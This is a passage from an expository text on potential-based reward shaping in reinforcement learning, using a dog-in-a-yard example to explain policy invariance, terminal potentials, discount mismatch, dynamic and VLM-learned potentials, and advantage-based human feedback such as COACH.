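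E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Ψ is then the best value of each state under the new reward. The small biscuits pass this test, with Ψ equal to about 0.86 at A, 0.91 at B, 0.95 at C and 1 at D. To apply it, however, the designer has to know which actions are optimal, and that is normally what she wants the agent to find out.

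The optimal policies are also not the only thing one might want to preserve.

| What should stay the same | Changes of reward that preserve it in a known task |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that passes the test with Ψ |
| The choices of an agent that picks better actions more often but not always (by a *softmax* rule) | Potential-based shaping; moving reward between outcomes with the same average |
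| Noisy human comparisons of whole episodes | Potential-based shaping with the same Φ for every starting state; changes to transitions that never occur |
| Noisy human comparisons of any two fragments of behaviour | Only changes to impossible transitions |

Multiplying the rewards by a constant greater than 1 makes a softmax agent more consistent in its choices, while potential-based shaping leaves its choice probabilities unchanged. Shaping does affect comparisons between trajectory fragments, because a fragment can start and end in any state. It changes the return of a T-step fragment by γ^T Φ(end) − Φ(start), which differs from one fragment to another.

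Potential-based shaping also has the advantage of not depending on the transition probabilities. Without a potential, a designer might add 1 when a move succeeds and subtract 4 when it fails, which averages to zero if the move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the success rate rises to 90 per cent, the same rewards add 0.5 per attempt on average, and the designer has to correct them. Shaping rewards based on a potential don't need correcting when the probabilities change.

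### Choosing a potential

Any bounded potential leaves the best policies unchanged, so the designer can choose one purely for how quickly the agent learns. Klassen points out that learning would be easy if the potential Φ were equal to the best values V∗, which suggests using an estimate of V∗ as the potential.

Ng, Harada and Russell tested two ways of making such an estimate. The first was for a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1, there was no discounting, and each attempted move succeeded with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Random moves in the open are as likely to help as to hurt, so an agent heading for the goal can expect to get about 0.8 of a step closer each time. If it is d steps away, it needs roughly d/0.8 moves, so the potential was

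Φ₀(s) = −d/0.8

On a 10-by-10 grid, for example, the start is 18 steps from the goal and has a potential Φ₀ of −22.5. A step towards the goal earns 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and a step away earns −2.25. The experiments also used half of Φ₀, which changes these rewards to about −0.38 and −1.63. With either potential, the agent loses 2 in total by stepping forward and back, the same as without shaping.

Distance was not enough in the other task, where the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The shortest way to the goal might miss them all. Here, the potential depended on the number n of flags the agent had already collected:

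Φ₀(s) = −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t

where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The task has five legs, and the 0.5 places the agent halfway along its current one. With no flags, the potential is −0.9t, and each flag adds 0.2t. Between flags it doesn't change, so the agent gets no guidance on how to find the next one. The experiments also included a more finely tuned estimate. The agent could not earn the bonus for a flag twice, because the state included a record of the flags it had collected.

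Klassen concludes from these experiments that thinking in terms of potentials helps designers find useful shaping rewards in practice. The estimates were crude, and one was deliberately set to half the size it should have been.

A potential doesn't have to represent everything that matters about a task. The distance potential in Fido's yard gives the flowerbed at E the same rating as the path at C, so from B he earns 0.8 for stepping onto either. The owner's penalty of 1 keeps him out of the flowers, so the potential only has to draw him towards the house.

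### Shaping as a head start

Q-learning needs an initial guess for each entry in its table, and a designer who knows something about the task can use that knowledge to choose the guesses. Wiewiora proved that this much older technique has exactly the same effect as potential-based shaping.

Take two Q-learners. One starts with the values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task's own reward. Suppose that both go through the same sequence of moves and have so far made the same corrections to their tables. After a move from s to s′, the first learner's error is

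r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's entries are higher by Φ(s′) in the new state and by Φ(s) in the old one, so its error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal because Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′ and can be taken out of the maximum. Both learners therefore make the same correction. Since neither had made any corrections at the start, by induction their corrections stay equal as long as they have the same experience.

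Their tables continue to differ by Φ(s), but this doesn't affect their behaviour if they choose actions only by the differences between the values in a state. Wiewiora shows that this covers the usual methods, which are always picking the action with the highest value, doing so except for an occasional random action, and using a softmax rule. With any of these methods, the two learners pick each action with the same probabilities, even though only one receives the extra rewards. The result also extends to several relatives of Q-learning.

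This is another reason shaping can't change what the agent finally learns. A learner that explores enough ends up with the same values whatever its initial values were, though these can greatly affect how long it takes. Wiewiora notes that in a deterministic task, the time to reach the goal grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are too high, but can grow exponentially if they are too low.

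Guesses that are too high can cause a different problem. The potential in Fido's yard, for example, is equivalent to starting all three entries for D at 3, when the best move from there is worth only 1. Suppose Fido has a learning rate of 0.5 and enters the house for the first time. His entry for that move drops from 3 to 2, while the entries for going back to C and for stepping into the flowers are still at 3. The next time he reaches the doorstep, he therefore chooses one of those moves instead of entering the house. He will eventually go back to entering the house, but only after trying the other moves has lowered their entries too.

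If the owner divides all the potentials by 4, the entries for D start at 0.75. Entering the house then raises the entry for that action to 0.875, so Fido goes in again next time. Each step up the path still earns a positive shaping reward, and entering the house now earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 instead of −2.

Wiewiora advises designers who store values in a table to set the initial values and leave the rewards alone. This is harder when the agent estimates values with a neural network, because the designer can't set each value individually, but shaping rewards are still easy to add.

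### A potential from a vision-language model

Rating the position of a robot arm that is supposed to open a microwave is harder than measuring the distance to a house on a grid. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, to do the rating. The model receives a short description of the goal and two pictures from the agent's training, and it indicates which picture is closer to the goal or gives no preference.

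A small neural network then learns a score r for each picture, so that pictures the model prefers tend to score higher. The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and terminal states have a potential of 0. The limit of 0.9 is there because the reward at the goal is 1, and Müller and Kudenko want the agent to gain something by arriving even after it loses the potential. The owner achieves the same when she divides Fido's potentials by 4. As training continues, the vision-language model compares new pictures and the researchers update the potential.

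They tested the method on simulated robot arms, using two models small enough to run on a single graphics card. The task reward was 1 for each step the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, many training runs never reached the goal. With the learned potential, agents learned faster on all five main tasks. In the two simpler tasks, pressing a button and opening a window, every run was close to the best policy within 200,000 steps. Progress was slower and less reliable in the three kitchen tasks.

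The most useful comparison is with an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, which adds the learned score to the reward directly. It did about as well as the potential on the window and the microwave, but it interfered with learning on the button, a stove burner and a light switch. This is to be expected if the vision-language model makes mistakes, because an agent that receives the score itself can keep collecting it by holding the arm in a position that the model wrongly scores highly. If the score serves as a potential, staying there adds no reward. However, each method had only five runs per task.

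The models made many mistakes. Müller and Kudenko checked 10,000 comparisons per task against the true positions of the arm and the object. Always choosing the same picture would have been right 49.5 per cent of the time.

| Task | Correct labels (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3 |
| Stove burner | 70.2 |
| Light switch | 60.4 |
| Button | 59.4 |
| Window | 54.7 |
| Door | 48.5 |
| Drawer | 47.7 |

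The last four tasks used a different model from the kitchen tasks, and it chose the second picture at least 80 per cent of the time, regardless of the pictures' order. Even so, agents learned faster with a potential built from the button labels than with a detailed reward that people had designed for that task. On the door and drawer tasks, where the labels were no better than chance, agents with the potential did slightly better than agents with only the task reward, but far worse than agents with the human-designed reward.

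To separate the effects of label quality and task difficulty, the researchers replaced the vision-language model on the door task with a program that knew the right answers and gave wrong ones at a chosen rate. They ran each setting 20 times. Learning was clearly faster when at least 60 per cent of the labels were right. When most were wrong, the potential drew the agent away from the goal, and at first it learned more slowly than with no shaping. It still learned to open the door, even when every label was wrong.

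Policy invariance explains why wrong labels did not make some other behaviour optimal, but it doesn't explain why, at every level of label accuracy, agents with wrong labels eventually did better than agents with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that seeking higher potential makes an agent explore more widely, even when the potential leads it in the wrong direction.

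## Conditions the guarantee depends on

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged because almost all of the extra reward cancels. After T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't choose its starting state s₀, but it can influence s_T, the state in which the episode ends, so the first term may still change which policy is best. The cancellation also requires the learner to discount by the same γ as the shaping formula, and each state's potential to be the same when the agent leaves it as when the agent entered it. Even when these conditions hold, the agent may not find the best policy in the available training time.

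### Endings need a potential of zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states, g₁ and g₂. From the state before them, an agent can go to g₁ for no reward or to g₂ for a reward of 100, so it should go to g₂. Suppose the designer assigns a potential of 1,000 to g₁, 10 to g₂ and 0 to the state before them. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for going to g₁ and 100 + 10γ for going to g₂, so it prefers g₁ whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

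A potential of 1,000 in the middle of a task does no harm, because the agent loses it again when it leaves that state. But the agent never leaves a final state, so it keeps whatever potential that state has. Giving every final state a potential of zero prevents this, which is why the house in Fido's yard had a potential of 0 even though it is the best place to be.

Grześ had earlier suggested a different remedy, setting the shaping reward for the last step to zero, but this only moves the problem back one step. The agent then keeps γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)), the discounted potential of the last state before the ending, which can still affect which ending it chooses.

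A non-zero potential at the end of an episode can change the best policy even when there is only one ending. If the house had a potential of −2, then at γ = 0.9 Fido would lose 1.8 for it on entering and gain only 1 from his owner, so he would do better to stay outside for ever. Klassen's row of four positions has a goal with a potential of 9, but his example has no discounting and he assumes that every policy finishes. Grześ shows that the same constant at every ending is harmless in that case, because every policy collects it in full.

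With several agents, the wrong potential can create a new stable outcome. In one game, two agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones, but the first agent can instead take a safe route worth 9. A *Nash equilibrium* is an arrangement in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Choosing different actions is not a Nash equilibrium in this game, because the first agent would rather take the safe route, but it becomes one if the designer gives the −10 ending a large enough potential.

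### When time runs out

Designers usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. If the final state s_T keeps its usual potential, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains in the agent's return. The table shows γ^T, the fraction of the potential that remains.

| γ | 8 steps | 100 steps | 324 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
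| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Suppose Fido's owner ends every walk after eight steps, γ is 0.9, and the path tiles A to D have potentials of 0 to 3. Going straight home is worth 0.729 to Fido. If he dawdles on the path and is on C when time runs out, he keeps a discounted potential of 0.9⁸ × 2, or about 0.86, so he dawdles. With a limit of fourteen steps or more, the discounted potential is small enough that going straight home is best again.

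Grześ treats a state where the designer cuts an episode short as terminal, so its potential must be zero in that episode. The same state can keep its usual potential in any episode that continues past it.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode restores the guarantee, but it can hinder learning when the agent can't observe how much time is left. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained agents to cross a grid within 250 steps, with a penalty of 1 per step. In some versions the potentials were large negative numbers, so resetting them to zero at the end of an episode produced a large reward. Some agents kept returning to the spot where an earlier episode had run out of time, and did not learn the way to the goal before training ended.

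If the time limit is only a convenience of training, the learner can instead treat it as an interruption. It keeps the usual potential at s_T and adds its estimate of what it could still have earned from there. Shaping lowers the correct estimate by exactly Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover potential. The right treatment depends on whether running out of time is part of the task.

### One discount factor for the shaping and the learner

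Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the γ in the shaping formula must be the same γ the learner uses. To see why, suppose the owner again sets each tile's potential to minus its distance from the house (A −4, B −3, C −2, D −1 and E −2) and calculates the shaping rewards with γ = 0.9.

The loop from B through C, D and E earns 1.2, 1.1, −0.8 and −0.7, a sum of +0.8. A dog that discounts at 0.9 earns as much by walking home as by looping, so the loop is harmless. For a dog that discounts at 0.99, one lap is worth 0.83 and looping forever is worth about 21. Walking home from B earns only 3.3 in shaping rewards, so the loop is now a positive reward cycle and the dog has reason to prefer it.

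The owner's penalty of 1 for stepping into the flowers would turn this loop into a small loss. But he can stay on the path and pace between A and B, which is worth about 35 starting from A, while going home is worth 5.5, including the reward for entering the house.

He gains most at the far end of the path because of how the mismatch enters the formula. One can split the shaping reward into two parts:

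0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.09Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is correct shaping for a learner with γ = 0.99, so it can't change the best policy. The rest rewards Fido for staying away from home, because every move earns him 0.09 for each step between his new tile and the house. A much smaller mismatch would also change the best policy, since from A, pacing beats going home once Fido's discount factor is above about 0.92. So a designer who adjusts the learner's discount factor during development has to recalculate the shaping rewards each time.

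Leaving γ out of the formula is the same mistake if the learner discounts. Suppose the owner goes back to the potentials of 0 to 3, with 0 for the house, and gives a shaping reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). At γ = 0.9, entering the house from D gives Fido 1 − 3 = −2, while pacing between D and C forever gives him a discounted total of about −0.53, so he stays outside.

### Potentials that change during training

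A designer may want to revise the potential as she learns more about the task, or have a program do so. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this is safe if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent entered it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrives in s′. The potential added when the agent arrives in a state is then the same one subtracted when it leaves, even if the designer has changed that state's potential in between, so the sum cancels as before. The potentials must still be bounded, and a state where an episode ends must still have a potential of zero.

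Subtracting a tile's current potential when Fido leaves it, instead of the potential it had when he arrived, can create a positive reward cycle. Suppose the owner wants him to explore, so she gives each tile a potential of 1 that drops to 0 while he is standing on it. Under the correct rule, he gains 0.9 for entering a tile and loses 1 for leaving it. The net loss of 0.1 per move adds up to a discounted total of −1 over an endless walk, the same shaping reward as for going home. If she subtracts the current potential instead, he loses nothing on leaving, because the tile he is on has a potential of 0, so he gains 0.9 on every move. Pacing forever is then worth 9, compared with about 3.2 for going home.

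Devlin and Kudenko showed experimentally that an agent can settle on a policy while the potential is still changing, which researchers had assumed was impossible. In a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, the agent lost 1 per step and gained 100 at the goal. Each time it entered a state, the program drew a new random potential for that state between 0 and 50. In another version, the upper limit was the state's distance from the goal, which tended to lure the agent away from the goal. They ran each version 100 times, for 1,000 episodes each time. The agents took longer to learn than agents without shaping, as expected when the potential gives no useful guidance, but they all learned the 41-step route.

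Another experiment used random potentials in the two-agent game, this time with a safe route worth 5. Without shaping, the agents learned to match their actions, which was the best outcome, less than 10 per cent of the time. With random shaping they did so more often, even when the potentials favoured the −10 outcome, which they never settled on. The shaping did not change the set of equilibria, but it did change which one the agents reached.

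Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and choosing initial values also no longer holds if the potential changes during training. The designer sets the initial values before training, so they can't reflect later changes.

Many algorithms store past moves and learn from each of them repeatedly, and the potential may have changed since the agent made the move. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the program recalculates the new state's potential but not the old state's, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recalculates both with the current potential, the stored rewards are ordinary potential-based shaping for that potential. The learning problem then changes slightly after every update, and the proof does not cover how well the agent learns under those changes. Müller and Kudenko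 recalculated both when they learned a potential from a vision-language model's judgements.

### The best policy and the policy the agent learns

Adding the same number to the potential of every nonterminal state doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it changes the total shaping reward of every finished episode by the same amount. But in their 2025 experiments, Müller and Kudenko found that such a shift could determine whether an agent learned anything useful before training ended.

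The reason is the agent's initial Q-values. Suppose every entry in a Q-learner's table starts at Q₀. The first time the agent tries a move, it moves the entry for that move from Q₀ toward the reward plus γQ₀. The entry therefore rises if the reward, including shaping, is above (1 − γ)Q₀, and falls if it is below.

If Fido's table starts at 10 and γ is 0.9, the threshold is 1. With potentials of 0 to 3 on the path, he earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the steps up to the doorstep, so each correct move's value in the table falls and he tries something else next time. If his owner lowers the potential of every tile by 10, each move between tiles earns 1 more. The steps up the path then earn 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, all above the threshold, and going back from D to C earns −0.2, which is below it.

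In general, if the task gives a reward of r on every ordinary step, the designer should add

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

to each step's reward, which she does by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potentials. An agent that has just tried a move for the first time will then favour it only if it has a positive shaping reward. The remedy doesn't carry over to the last step, because the potential of an ending has to stay at zero. A large shift therefore makes every ending look either very attractive or very unattractive at first, whether or not it is the goal.

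Müller and Kudenko tested the formula on a grid where only the goal carried a reward, with γ = 0.95 and tables that started at −1, 0 or 1. The correct shifts for these starting values were to raise the potentials by 1, leave them unchanged and lower them by 1, respectively. For each starting value, only the agents with the matching shift learned the best route within 250,000 steps, and the others did not improve. In a separate test on a 25-by-25 grid, even the ideal potential, V∗, did not succeed within 100,000 steps when the table started at −1 or 1.

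The results were similar but less exact with neural networks, where nobody sets the initial values directly. In mountain car, the agent receives a reward of -1 per step, and the potential was the car's speed. Under the formula, adding about 1 per step should cancel this penalty. That shift gave the best policies, and the only other setting that solved the task reliably was no shift. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Every shift that added to the reward per step left the agent close to the worst possible score, probably because such a shift makes the potentials strongly negative, so the agent gets a large reward for the step on which the pole falls and the episode ends.

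The shaping reward for small steps can also mislead the agent at first. If the potential rises from Φ to Φ + δ, the shaping reward is γ(Φ + δ) − Φ, which is negative when δ is less than Φ(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 1, the agent is penalized for any increase smaller than about 0.01. With negative potentials, it is rewarded for small steps in the wrong direction. These rewards still cancel over a whole episode, but the agent's value estimates don't reflect that early in training.

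#### Navigation with a limited view

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* compares several kinds of shaping on two small navigation tasks. In both, the agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the other through a single gap in a dividing line. The line is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and touching the lava ends the episode with no reward. Each episode has a new map and lasts at most 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around it. The guarantee still applies to this agent because the shaping rewards cancel along every path, except for the 4 per cent of the potential that can remain at the time limit.

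The researchers trained the agents with PPO at γ = 0.99 and changed only the reward. They ran each condition ten times, for 160 runs, and chose their main comparisons and statistical tests in advance. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around the wall or lava, both scaled to −1 at the start. The table gives the average score for each condition, which is roughly the success rate over the whole of training.

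| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Both potentials preserve the best policy, but only the shortest-path potential improved learning, and only with lava. Without shaping, the agent's main difficulty in the lava task was finding the gap. The shortest-path potential leads it through the gap, while the straight-line potential often leads it up to the lava. The shortest-path potential's gain over no shaping was clear with the smaller view (p = 0.007) and borderline with the larger one (p = 0.0499). With the wall and the smaller view, the straight-line potential made learning reliably worse. When the agent received a bonus for every gain in closeness but no penalty for moving away, it did not learn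 either task in any of the 20 runs.

Shaping also made the agents die more often early in training. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5 per cent of episodes ended in lava without shaping, compared with 28.9 per cent with the shortest-path potential and 53.3 per cent with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7, 43.0 and 58.2 per cent.

Giving endings a potential of zero has the side effect that any ending brings an immediate reward when all other potentials are negative. Suppose the potential of each of Fido's tiles is minus its distance from the house, and a hole in the hedge at A leads to the street, where the walk ends with no other reward. At γ = 0.9, he gets 4 at once for going through the hole, but only 1.3 for the first step up the path. The discounted shaping rewards on the way home also add up to 4, so the reward for entering the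 house makes going home the better choice, but he can't know this until he has learned the whole route. Similarly, with the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal got about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about 0.12 for a step in the right direction.

The low score of 0.65 for the wall and the smaller view comes mostly from three of the ten runs, which never learned the task. In almost every episode, these agents moved in loops until time ran out. The researchers at first attributed this to the shaping reward, which was plausible because, with negative potentials, an agent that stays where it is earns (γ − 1)Φ(s) per step, a small positive reward. Discounting offsets this in the long run, but the undiscounted total was higher when these agents ran out of time (2.5 to 2.8) than when they reached the goal (about 2.1).

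To test this, the researchers raised all the potentials by 1, except at the endings, so that the agent now received a small penalty for standing still. Two of ten new runs still never learned. Across all ten, 47 per cent of test episodes contained a loop, compared with 41 per cent before the change, a difference well within the noise. The reward for standing still therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest two other explanations, which they did not test. An agent that sees only a few squares may be unable to learn values that depend on its position on the whole map, or the software's automatic rescaling of rewards may have distorted the shaping.

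## Turning judgements of actions into rewards that are safe to maximise

A potential assigns values to states, but Fido's owner may prefer to judge his moves. When she gave +1 for each right move and −1 for each wrong one, Fido could earn more by going around a loop than by reaching the house. She can still judge single moves without creating such a loop if the best move on each tile earns exactly zero and every other move earns less.

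### Nothing for the right move

The *optimal advantage* of an action compares taking it, and acting optimally from then on, with acting optimally from the start:

A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s)

V∗(s) is the largest Q∗ in that state, so the advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Potential-based shaping turns a task's own rewards into these advantages if the potential is V∗:

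E[R + γV∗(s′) − V∗(s)] = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s)

*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren et al., 2019) argues that no potential makes learning easier than the optimal value function, because with it the agent can tell from the next reward alone whether its action was right.

The table gives the advantages for some of Fido's moves at γ = 0.9, with task rewards of +1 for the house and −1 for each step onto a garden tile. The last column shows the owner's earlier verdicts.

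| Move | Task reward | Optimal advantage | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, B to C or C to D | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| D into the house | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| D back to C | 0 | −0.19 | −1 |
| D down to E | −1 | −1.19 | −1 |
| E left to B | 0 | −0.171 | +1 |

From D, a lap through E, B and C now earns −1.19 − 0.9 × 0.171, or about −1.34, compared with 1.44 under the earlier verdicts. The owner used to reward the step from E to B because it took Fido out of the flowers, but that step also takes him further from the house than stepping up to D would.

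If no single step gets a positive reward, no loop can have a positive total. Each right move on the walk home gets zero reward and every wrong move gets a negative one, so a reward-maximising dog goes home. A dog with γ = 0 does the same, because the right move gets the highest reward on every tile. The learner's discount factor no longer matters. With other potentials, the shaping formula and the learner had to use the same γ, but here a dog with γ = 0.99 can safely learn from advantages that his owner calculated with γ = 0.9.

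The owner doesn't need the exact advantages. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove that if the largest reward available in every state is zero, the optimal policies are those that always choose an action with zero reward. So if she knows the right move on each tile, she can give 0 for that move and −1 for any other.

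Suppose she instead gives 1 for a right move and 0 for a wrong one. This only adds 1 to every mark, and a dog with γ = 0 behaves as before. But a dog with γ = 0.9, starting at D, can now earn about 4.7 by pacing between D and C forever, compared with 1 for going in.

A much smaller constant brings the problem back. If the owner uses the exact advantages, pacing forever from D gives Fido a total of −1, because he never enters the house, which is worth 1. Adding a constant c to every mark makes his total 10c − 1 for pacing and c for entering, so he paces if c is above 1/9. In general the threshold is (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

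A negative constant encourages Fido to end the walk early. Suppose a hole in the hedge at A leads to the street and carries no task reward. Leaving through it has an advantage of −0.729. Subtracting more than about 0.3 from every mark makes Fido leave through the hole, because the walk home takes four steps and the hole takes only one.

With no discounting and no cost for walking, V∗ is 1 on every path tile, so stepping back also has an advantage of zero, and a dog that breaks ties badly may never get home. Another complication is that the shaped reward equals the advantage only on average. If the door sticks, so that Fido gets in on 80 per cent of his attempts and otherwise stays at D, V∗(D) is about 0.976. The same correct move then earns about +0.024 when the door opens and −0.098 when it sticks. These rewards average to zero over many attempts, but a single failed attempt looks like a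 punishment.

The larger difficulty is finding V∗, since a designer who knew it would already have solved the task. Zou and colleagues train a neural network on many related tasks, such as different mazes, and use its value estimates as the potential in a new task. Someone who knows the task could also judge the agent's moves, but people don't seem to judge moves by comparing them with perfect behaviour.

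### Judging a move against the learner's habits

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose that people judge an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does. The comparison is then with the learner's present policy π:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Suppose that whenever Fido reaches D, he steps down into the flowers and comes back up, so he never gets home. At γ = 0.9, V^π(D) is −1/(1 − 0.81), or about −5.26. Under this habit, going back to C has an advantage of +1, and entering the house about +6.26. Once he has learned to enter the house every time, the same two moves have advantages of −0.19 and 0.

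A trainer who gives these marks would at first reward the step back to C as an improvement and later punish it. Her reward for entering the house would also disappear as the dog mastered the move. This could explain why teachers in Ho and colleagues' experiments gave smaller rewards as the dog improved.

To test whether feedback depends on the learner's habits, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two episodes, the dog was bad (it walked straight through the green), alright (it avoided the green but took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third episode, every dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback people gave for the first step of that episode, on a scale from −50 to 50.

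| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad before and punish it otherwise. Feedback for the bad dog differed significantly from feedback for each of the others (p < 0.01), so a fixed mark for each move can't describe it. The advantage doesn't describe it exactly either, because people punished an alright dog for taking the detour again, even though repeating its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero. They may have expected the dog to improve by the third episode.

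#### The COACH algorithm

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Its policy assigns a probability to each action, controlled by a set of adjustable numbers θ. After an action with mark f, the algorithm changes θ by

Δθ = αf × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely, so a positive mark raises the action's probability and a negative mark lowers it. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent taking some actions more often than others. Standard algorithms of this type, known as *policy gradient* methods, calculate an estimate of the advantage, and COACH uses the person's mark f as that estimate instead.

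Adding up such judgements over time is also safe if they are true advantages. An advantage is Q^π − V^π, and V^π is the average of Q^π over the actions the agent takes, so later judgements average to zero under its current policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to prove that E-COACH, a variant of COACH, converges, though possibly only to a local optimum. The original COACH leaves out part of the discounting, so it can behave as if γ were 1 and settle on a policy that is wrong for the task.

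Shah and colleagues also prove convergence when the marks are 1 for a correct action and 0 for an incorrect one. In their proof, the correct policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which assumes that correct actions can keep earning 1 forever. If entering the house ends the walk, this assumption fails, and Fido can again earn more by pacing. To prevent this, the owner could keep rewarding him after he goes in, or subtract 1 from both marks.

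Real trainers can't give marks as precise as 6.26. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version of COACH for neural networks in which the only marks are −1, 0 and 1. They show which way to change the policy but not the size of the advantage. If the trainer keeps giving 1 for every correct move after the agent has mastered it, the marks no longer average to zero.

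#### A robot that learned in two minutes

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. It learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball, in less than two minutes each. The trainer could give feedback of +1, −1 or +4. To allow for delay, COACH also applied the feedback to earlier actions, with a weight that shrank by 5 per cent per action for +1 and −1, and by 0.01 per cent for +4. At the slower rate, the weight takes almost four minutes to halve, so a single +4 reinforced nearly everything the robot had done in the session.

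The trainer used this to teach the robot to drive to a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave it feedback of +4. TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, failed to learn this task or to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, though it learned the three simpler behaviours.

TAMER also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still in front of the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once more, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the reward TAMER predicted for staying still. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes an action more likely.

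This study shows that COACH can work on a physical robot, but the only trainer was a co-author who knew how the algorithm used the marks. The study doesn't show that untrained people would do as well, or that COACH would avoid cycles with their feedback.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

People can also give feedback by comparing two short clips of behaviour. The usual method fits a function g to these comparisons, so that the preferred clip tends to have the higher total g. It then trains an agent to maximise g as its reward. This assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward.

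Knox and colleagues argue that people are more likely to compare how far each clip departs from the best behaviour, which they call its *regret*. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its optimal advantages. Suppose one clip shows Fido walking from B to C to D and another shows him walking from C to B to A. Neither contains any task reward, so someone who counted only reward would have no preference. But the advantages sum to 0 in one and to about −0.325 in the other. The probability of preferring the clip in which he approaches the house is then

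1/(1 + e^(−0.325)) ≈ 0.58

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that regret predicted human preferences better than total reward did. If so, a program meant to learn a reward function from these preferences actually learns an approximation of the optimal advantage.

With a perfect approximation, the mistake is harmless. The agent maximises numbers that are zero for right actions and negative for wrong ones, so it learns the right policy. The further training is unnecessary, though, because the agent could have just picked the action with the largest g in each state.

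An imperfect approximation can bring back positive reward cycles. The clips in each pair have the same number of steps, so adding a constant to g at every step changes both totals equally. This leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. An agent that picks the action with the largest g is unaffected, but one that maximises the sum of g may repeat a cycle forever if the constant is too high, or end the task as soon as it can if the constant is too low.

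Without discounting, whether the agent finishes depends on the loop with the highest total g. If that total is positive, the agent can increase its return without limit by repeating the loop, so it never finishes. If the total is negative, any policy that never finishes has a return of minus infinity, so the agent always finishes. Either outcome is a problem only if the task requires the other.

Knox and colleagues tested this rule in 90 small gridworlds, using artificial preferences generated from regret. Maximising the sum of g and picking the largest g performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. The rule correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of these, and both methods were close to optimal in the other two. The confusion was usually harmless in these tests, but where it mattered, loops accounted for almost all of the difference.

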